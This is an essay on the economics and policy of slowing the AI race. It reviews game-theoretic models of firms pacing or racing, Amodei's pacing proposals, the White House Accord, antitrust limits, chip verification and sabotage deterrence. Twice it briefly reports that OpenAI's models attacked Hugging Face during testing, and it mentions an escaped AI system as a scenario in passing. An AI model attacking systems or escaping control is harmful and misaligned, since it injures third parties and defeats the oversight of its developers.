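At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask why it is so hard. If every firm would rather slow down as long as its rivals do, they might manage it by watching and responding to each other, without a treaty or a law.

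Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, unlike the labs in Gan's model, which can't respond to each other.

### A race against a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is all the progress it has made so far. A safety threshold, meaning the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. The danger depends on D, the distance between the more capable firm and the threshold:

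hazard = 0 if D ≤ 0

hazard = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a jump in risk as soon as the leading firm crosses the threshold, and φ(D) is any further risk that builds up with distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns

profit = exp(αA − βB)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance at the same pace. A pause doesn't make existing models safer, but it allows time for the threshold to rise.

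Suppose a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year. Each unit raises its own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 15%. The threshold rises by half a unit a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. A firm on the threshold can stay there by going at half speed, which is called pacing.

Two losses determine whether a firm paces: the profit growth it gives up by pacing alone, and the profit growth it gives up if its rival paces too. A firm that paces alone gives up half a unit of capability a year, which lowers its profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year. If its rival paces too, the firm gets 7.5 of those points back, so each firm loses only 2.5.

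| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| **Below 2.5%** | Both race |
| **2.5% to 10%** | Both race, or both pace |
| **Above 10%** | Both pace |

In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to a firm. The table covers firms that start at the threshold and use strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety.

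### Why each outcome arises

When the hazard is below 2.5% a year, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together, so they aren't trapped and wouldn't want even a pact they could enforce. Outsiders might feel very differently, since a hazard of 2% a year adds up to a 33% chance of disaster over 20 years. If firms took some of outsiders' losses into account, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

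At a hazard of 5% and a discount rate of 10% a year, both firms would rather pace, because pacing together is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 10. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 10% a year to avoid a 5% hazard, and it avoids that hazard only while it is still ahead. Each firm should therefore pace if it expects its rival to pace, and race if it expects its rival to race whatever happens. The same technology, profits and danger could lead to either equilibrium.

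Above 10%, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The rival is still below the threshold, so nobody is in danger until it catches up. Constant racing by both firms therefore can't be an equilibrium.

The firms also have to start early enough. If they are level at a hazard of 5% but have already passed the threshold, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 4.6 years. If catching up would take longer, the lost growth and the continuing danger make pausing worth less than racing.

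Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a firm doesn't have to slow down as much to stay on the threshold. If the threshold rose by three-quarters of a unit a year, the cutoffs would fall to 1.25% and 5%. Gan's racing labs responded to better safety research by going faster, but they had no way to reward each other for slowing down.

### Models that rivals can't see

A developer's best internal model may be months ahead of anything it has released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also covers this case by assuming that a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. Each firm paces as long as its rival's released models are consistent with pacing, and otherwise races.

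A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival can react, and the longer the rival takes to react, the larger the lead. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, because both firms are then going as fast as they can. In the example above, with a hazard of 5%, pacing can survive a delay of up to 4.7 years. At 3%, pacing is barely worthwhile even if both firms do it, so it can't survive a delay of more than 11 months. The length of the delay matters only between the two cutoffs, because pacing is never sustainable below the lower one and always sustainable above the upper one.

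Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside each firm, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. But they assume that a model is harmless until its release, which is too optimistic. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so hidden progress can be dangerous as well as tempting.

### How far do firms go if stopping is final?

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, both firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped. The firms then keep earning profits from what they have built.

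Suppose profits respond to capability as before, and the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every year. A firm that carries on alone raises its profit by 20% a year, so it stops when the hazard reaches 20%, after 4.3 years. The chance of a disaster by then is 24%. If the firms could choose one stopping date for both, they would stop after 2.3 years, when the hazard reached 5%, because advancing together raises their profits by only 5% a year. The chance of a disaster by then would be about 6%.

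Even if each firm can see exactly what the other is doing, they won't stop at the earlier date, 2.3 years. A firm that stopped then would lose profit and still face the danger, because its rival would continue for another two years. After 4.3 years, the rival has nothing more to gain by continuing alone. Each firm then knows that if it stops, the other will notice and stop too, so both stop.

This is Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound: the point where a firm would stop if an equally capable rival had already stopped. Their lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress at all, which is also where a monopolist would stop. The two bounds coincide in this example because a rival's progress doesn't affect the percentage gain a firm gets from its own. They differ if a close rival makes each further step more valuable, for example because customers switch to whichever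 product is slightly better. With the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, the chance of disaster is 44% if the firms stop at the lower bound and 78% if they stop at the upper bound. Perfect transparency therefore ends the race, but possibly at a level of risk that nobody outside the two firms would accept.

These bounds assume that the danger ends when development stops. If each advance left behind a permanent risk, firms would weigh the gain from another advance only against the risk it added. A high risk that didn't rise with further development would then give them no reason to stop. It could even prolong the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

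### Slow news and distrust

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the rival falls behind and is still exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both firms racing forever can be an equilibrium, which makes disaster eventually certain. If the delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the upper bound. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, the overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

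Distrust between firms does more damage. Suppose the hazard is now a constant 25% a year, so each firm would stop at once if it knew the other would too. By the paper's formulas, a firm gets the equivalent of ten years of current profit if both stop together, 3.3 years if both race forever, and only two years if it stops and its rival never does. A firm will therefore stop first only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to follow.

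| Average time before the rival notices | Lowest chance of a willing rival that justifies stopping first |
|---|---|
| **5 years** | 58% |
| **1 year** | 25% |
| **No delay** | 17% |

Better monitoring reduces the trust a firm needs, but it needs some trust even if it learns instantly what its rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh call a rival that never stops "crazy", but a rival that believed the danger was tiny would behave the same way. The more rivals a firm has, the less likely it is that all of them are willing to stop. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of being willing, the chance that all four are willing is 41%.

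### When faster detection backfires

Both firms could plan to stop on the same date. If each is slow to learn what the other has done, this takes less trust than having one firm stop first, but each will be tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof is dangerous if it takes years to arrive but carries little risk if it takes weeks. Better monitoring can therefore lead both firms to wait, in which case neither stops.

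In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is so high that two racing firms would survive for only a year on average. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. That is enough for both to stop immediately if news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. If the average delay is between about seven and 28 months, the firms no longer stop early, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to be the first to stop.

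Even then, two rational firms might still race forever. If the odds that a rival is rational were twice the minimum needed to justify stopping first, the chance that they would do so would be at most 25%. An 8% level of trust matters in this example only because racing is almost suicidal. But the example shows that monitoring can fail to help if firms use it as a reason to let someone else stop first.

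### Does the size of the catastrophe matter?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance researcher David Tan first posted in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states are deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the same reasoning could apply to firms. Let p be the chance that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, C each side's loss in a catastrophe, and I the leader's investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

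leader = pV − (1 − p)C − I

follower = −(1 − p)C

Suppose p is 80%, V is 100, C is 1,000 and I is 10. The leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200, so deploying is better than waiting by 70 even though the leader expects a loss. If C rises to 10,000, the payoffs fall to −1,930 and −2,000, but the difference is still 70 because the catastrophe term is the same in both and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases where a rational player deploys despite expecting a loss.

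The arithmetic is right, but Tan leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. In the example, both would then get zero, which is far better than −130. He excludes this option because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep going. He acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. That study looked at the choice before the race began.

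When Tan compares leading with following, he also assumes that waiting doesn't make anyone safer. His model lets the chance of safety rise with research time, but the comparison holds the deployment date fixed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lowers the danger at once, so a high enough hazard can make the leader slow down even against a rival that always races.

Firms also have less reason to race if the follower gets a share of the prize. If that share were 45% in Tan's example, leading would give a payoff of −166 and following −164, so each side would rather let the other deploy first. Fudenberg and Koh's trailing firm also keeps earning something. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the winner would take everything. It argues that a lead in AI may not bring decisive strategic power, even if AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and that such improvement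 would make losing control more likely.

Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "risk", which is how bad a catastrophe would be in Tan's result and how likely it is in Fudenberg and Koh's. A greater likelihood can deter deployment in Tan's model too, because it reduces the chance of collecting the prize. In the example, neither side would want to lead if the chance of safety were below 10%. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster that ends two companies affects their decisions in the same way as one that ends humanity.

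The severity of the catastrophe, C, no longer cancels out if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Leading is then better by 170 when C is 1,000, and by 1,070 when C is 10,000. The people most worried about catastrophe could therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

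The models also differ on what a serious but survivable accident would do. Tan expects it to have little effect unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, an accident could make restraint worthwhile if it convinced firms that the hazard was higher than they had thought. The training pauses of summer 2026 fit Fudenberg and Koh's view a little better, but were too short to show that an accident can end a race.

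### Is it better to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, but in these newer models openness mostly helps. The difference is that Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, so they can't respond when a rival cuts corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding. If a firm can see its rival's progress, it can punish a sprint and match a slowdown, so each has less to gain from sprinting.

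News that a rival is only a month behind could therefore be harmful if the next launch will decide the race, because it gives a firm reason to hurry, but useful if both firms have years to respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. An evaluator could avoid some of the danger of disclosure by reporting only whether a firm was keeping to a stated pace, not how capable its models were.

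Tan expects the effect of monitoring to change during the race. Early on, a leader with proof that its rival is years from deployment can spend more time on safety. Near the end, a trailing state could respond to proof that its rival is about to deploy by rushing out an unsafe system before it loses.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) write that during the Second World War the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the US government to delay the atomic bomb while scientists did more calculations. Uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of the reason the project kept its pace. But they cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Learning that a rival is no longer a threat doesn't slow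 a project down if the people running it have other reasons to continue.

### What would make restraint rational?

A firm would need to believe that the danger to its own future was large enough to justify a joint slowdown. In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 0.5% to 1% a year, below the lower cutoff of 2.5% for pacing in the earlier example. But the cutoff depends on what firms gain by advancing together. If rivals mostly took customers from each other, so that a unit of one firm's progress reduced the other's profit by 19% instead of 15%, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.5%. Pacing could then be an equilibrium at the risk levels in those surveys, although racing would be one too.

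The firm would also have to expect safety research to catch up within a few years, and expect to stay in business if it came second. It would need to see its rivals' internal progress soon enough to respond, and know that they could see its own. It would also need a reason to think they would slow down when it did. A rival's past pauses could provide that reason, but only if outsiders could confirm that the rival had really paused rather than moved the work to another model.

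Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models explains how firms that already expect each other to race would come to expect anything else. One of their examples suggests that a firm might lose little by testing whether its rival would stop racing too. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then starts racing again because the rival has kept racing. This lowers the firm's value by about 1.5%. In the same example, two firms that start level are each worth 16% more if they pace forever than if they race. A firm with a large lead would lose more by slowing down if its rival kept racing.

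## What could bind every competitor to the same limits?

A firm that slows down first has to guess what its rivals will do. A common rule removes this guesswork only if it covers every developer near the frontier, limits whatever creates the danger, and lets outsiders check compliance.

Even a moderate limit reduces risk more when it covers every lab. In Gan's main scenario, three labs racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three cut capability research from 50% of their computing to 10%, the chance falls to 52%. If only one does, it falls to 68%. Checking compliance also matters because the reward for winning remains even when a rule slows every lab equally, so a lab that secretly sped up would still improve its odds of winning.

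### Speed, computing power or release

Amodei proposes limiting the speed of AI development with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rod, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Anthropic's own 14-day version applies only to models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work.

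Developers could exploit both boundaries. Suppose the wait applied only to models at least 5% better than the one before. A developer could build ten in a row, each 4% better than the last, and end up with a model 48% better without waiting. It could also describe some capability research as safety work, since the two overlap. Even an honest developer could spend the wait improving its models with older AI and more chips.

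Computing power is easier to measure, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But a cap on the size of training runs would become less strict over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed four times the cap today would fit under it in two years. A developer could also split a large run into several smaller ones that build on each other, unless the rule counted them together.

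Capping the share of computing that goes to research, as Gan's common rule does, has a similar weakness. He assumes that a lab's computing doubles every six months and that four times as much research computing doubles the pace of progress. A lab that kept to a fixed share would still double its pace every year, even without help from better models.

A third kind of rule would require developers to make a safety case before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. In the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Such a rule targets the danger more directly than a cap on computing, but it depends on judgments much harder to check than a count of chips.

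A release rule also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A company that did this could keep using its best model to build a better one. OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face during testing, when a release rule would not yet have applied. Amodei's November outline would start earlier, with risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

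### What developers have asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune listed among the signatories Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Within a day or so, 1,224 people had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but they didn't ask for a slowdown to begin, and none of their companies had to change anything.

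Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 that had changed, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

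Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators could make a speed limit enforceable by reporting on unreleased models. But according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, the labs haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only some of a company's projects can't confirm that the company has slowed down, because the work could have moved to one of the others.

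Amodei's November outline for legislation kept the evaluators and added government power to block unsafe models. It would also limit pace through the waiting period and through safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, was the industry's first joint commitment after Amodei's September essay. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results.

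President Trump, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer is a party. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies don't have to publish their audit results, and the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under quite different standards.

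It also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, audits don't slow the race without such a limit. The signatories accepted that eventually turning the commitments into law might make sense. That would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own pace.

### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them or order a model off the EU market. That power could delay a release, but it doesn't limit how fast a company develops its next model.

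California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar approach.

Disclosure lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, but the company largely decides what to promise. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another that it follows. He also doubts that regulators could set requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game.

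| | Binding? | Limits on pace | Audits or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pacing the Frontier letter** | No | None, but asks for tools to set them | None |
| **Amodei's September plan** | No | To be agreed between companies | Embedded evaluators |
| **White House Accord** | No | None | Outside audits, with no duty to publish |
| **Amodei's November outline** | Would be, if enacted | Waiting period and safety thresholds | Outside audits, tests and evaluators |
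| **EU AI Act** | Yes | None on development | Developers' own evaluations, reports to regulators |
| **California's SB 53** | Yes | None | Disclosure |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | None | Disclosure |

None of the binding laws in the table limits pace; only non-binding proposals would. US politics may delay a binding limit for some time. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

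Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams.

### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

If Congress won't act, the companies could try to agree on limits themselves, but this might break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose three labs agree to delay their next models by six months. Their customers would have to use older products for longer, and none of the three would risk losing customers to the others. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a US law firm, warns that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

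Good intentions may not protect a safety pact from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. Their professional society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Agreeing to slow down can also be treated as an offence. In 1969, the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Unlike the carmakers, who delayed a technology that protected the public, AI labs would be slowing development for the sake of safety, but a judge would still have to decide whether that was their real motive.

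The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some antitrust protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of automatically condemning such work. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial, so labs would probably be safer agreeing on how to test a model than on when to launch it. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

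A government can avoid most of this antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for such a law. Congress could instead create a safe harbour, which would exempt agreements that meet set conditions. During the covid-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate medical supplies with some protection from antitrust claims. An exemption for AI could require government supervision and forbid discussion of prices. Gan thinks his model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

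### Who gains from a speed limit?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established firms could afford to comply, so new companies would never get started. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for customers and investment is dangerous. But he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

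The worry about compliance costs is easier to address. Rules can exempt small developers, as SB 53 does by reserving its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a small company could one day train a model as capable as today's best and still be exempt. Basing the exemption on the model's capability or the computing power used to train it, as well as the company's size, would reduce that risk.

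A bigger concern is that slowing every lab equally lengthens the leader's head start. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another and a rule makes both go at half speed. The second lab now needs 12 months to reach the point where the first lab is today, so the head start has doubled. A ceiling that no lab may pass until safety research catches up has the opposite effect, because the leader has to stop there and the others can draw level. Amodei's safety thresholds could work like this if every company faced the same ones. A leading company's support for a ceiling is better evidence of sincerity than its support for an equal slowdown, because it would lose its lead under a ceiling.

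Whoever enforces the limit also needs to be independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would give Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, but the regulator would still need a check on its own power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Courts and published decisions could limit that power, although they would also slow decisions that might be urgent.

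### What one state can check about another

A US law couldn't bind Chinese developers. When President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could help them avoid mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but neither measure limits what either state builds.

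A treaty limiting AI development would probably rely on counting chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what the chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the declared runs to check that the fingerprints matched.

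If 1% of a country's declared chips had worked on a secret training run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips. But sampling can't catch chips that inspectors don't know about, so the treaty would also have to track chips from the factory onwards. And a fingerprint can show that a large training run took place, but not how capable or dangerous the resulting model is. A treaty could therefore enforce a cap on computing more easily than a ceiling on capability or risk.

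### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that doesn't need a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have little to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in this position, because none would let a rival gain permanent control. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the AI Futures Project has outlined US–China cooperation backed by a similar threat.

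Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably wouldn't work. One difficulty is that a state can retaliate for a nuclear strike after it happens, but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, relying on whatever its spies can find out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to break through in a given year, and that the spies raise the alarm 90% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that posed no immediate threat, and each attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

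Sabotage might not stop the project for long either. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what researchers have learned, and they may have copies of the model elsewhere. States that feared attack would spread out and hide their data centres, which would make any treaty harder to verify. Cyberattacks are less likely than bombs to start a war, but they are easier to recover from. The threat of sabotage could still make a reckless bid for dominance less attractive, but it would do nothing about a race between companies in the same country.

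### Does restraint hand the lead to someone worse?

The most common argument against slowing down is that a less careful rival would take over. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

The size of a country's lead determines how long it can slow down alone before its rivals catch up. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and start going at half speed while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead would last 18 months. It would last longer if Chinese labs were partly copying American ones, by studying their products or stealing their models. If 40% of Chinese progress came from copying, Chinese labs would slow to 80% of their old speed, and the lead would last 30 months. Wiblin thinks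 it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models, in which case faster American progress would also speed up China's.

The argument also assumes that the rival would be more careless. Suppose the leader has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it rushes and a 10% chance if it takes its time, while a rival that overtook it would have a 40% chance. Taking more time lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe were also 20%, taking more time would never raise the overall risk. A government might still refuse to wait, because it also fears what the rival would do with a powerful AI that worked.

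Amodei proposes protecting the lead while slowing down, through tighter controls on exports of AI chips and better protection against theft (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Wiblin thinks export controls would also strengthen the US position in talks on a treaty. But the same measures give China a reason to distrust the proposal. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

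The worry about losing the lead is therefore a stronger objection to a long halt that only one country observes. One 90-day wait would use up only three months of the American lead, even if all development stopped during it. But if American companies had to stop like that twice a year and China never did, a 12-month lead would be gone in two years.

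## Would fewer developers, or only one, be safer?

A shared rule would limit every developer but leave several in business. A race could also ease if there were fewer developers, whether through mergers, a national project or one developer's victory over the rest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the danger. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making that AGI safe.

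### More firms, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the share that goes toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives. They also find that each firm can expect to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical number. Above that number, firms race even though each can expect to lose.

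A simpler race with made-up numbers shows the same pattern. The winner gets a prize of 100 unless its AGI causes a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 100. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed, so a winner that put 20% into speed and 80% into safety would have a 20% chance of causing one. A firm's odds of winning are proportional to what it spends on speed. AGI would take 20 months on average if the whole industry spent everything on speed, and proportionally longer if it spent less. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

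The table shows the Nash equilibrium for different numbers of firms. The industry's total resources are the same in every row, except in the last column.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Average result for each firm when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 17% | +67 | 14% |
| **2** | 23% | +16 | 22% |
| **3** | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| **6** | 27% | −15 | 28% |

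With six firms, each gains 12 on average from its chance of winning and loses 27 from the chance of catastrophe. A firm that quit would give up the 12 but still face nearly all of the 27, because its rivals would carry on. Quitting would delay AGI a little, but not by enough to make up for the lost 12. UChicago Harris (2026) suggests that this helps explain why some AI company leaders warn about catastrophe while investing heavily in the race. It may also explain why some of them support regulation, since a rule for everyone would relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

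The last column illustrates the paper's result that giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer below the critical number of firms and more dangerous above it. In this example, the critical number is three.

More resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With one or two firms, each expects to benefit from AGI, so it hurries partly out of impatience. When extra resources bring AGI closer, impatience matters less, and firms put a larger share of their resources into safety. With six firms, each expects to be worse off once AGI arrives, so it has some reason to delay AGI. Extra resources weaken that reason because they bring AGI closer whatever any one firm does. The firms still want to beat each other, so they put a larger share into speed.

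Even the single firm accepts a 17% chance of catastrophe, because it counts only its own loss of 100. If it had to count society's full loss of 10,000, it would accept only about 0.5%. In this example, reducing six firms to one helps much less than making that one firm count society's loss.

### Mergers, chips and a public lab

According to these results, the popular proposal to restrict computing power should make AGI safer if there are many firms, but could make it less safe if there are few, because each would cut safety more than speed. In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

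A regulator would have to know which side of the critical number the industry was on. In the simplified race, the critical number rises from three to seven if each company's loss from a catastrophe is 20 instead of 100. Whether five companies are too many therefore depends on the size of that loss, and the regulator can't observe how much a company's leaders fear a catastrophe.

Mergers can raise prices and slow useful innovation, and they leave customers with fewer alternatives if one product turns out to be dangerous. A government that approved mergers to improve safety would also need a way to make the merged company spend its extra resources on safety.

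Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a publicly funded lab that puts safety ahead of speed. It could win the race with a safer system, and it could make private firms more careful, since they would have less to fear from losing to it than to a reckless rival. Suppose private labs have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if they win and the public lab has a 10% chance. If the public lab wins a third of the time, the overall chance falls from 25% to 20%. But a lab that spends little on speed may seldom win, and the politicians who funded it might not let it lose.

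### When firms wait for each other

A firm can learn from a rival's mistakes, so it has a reason to let the rival deploy first. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms have each built an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy its system at once, or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to deploy it. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the next period. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps most of the market if its rival enters later.

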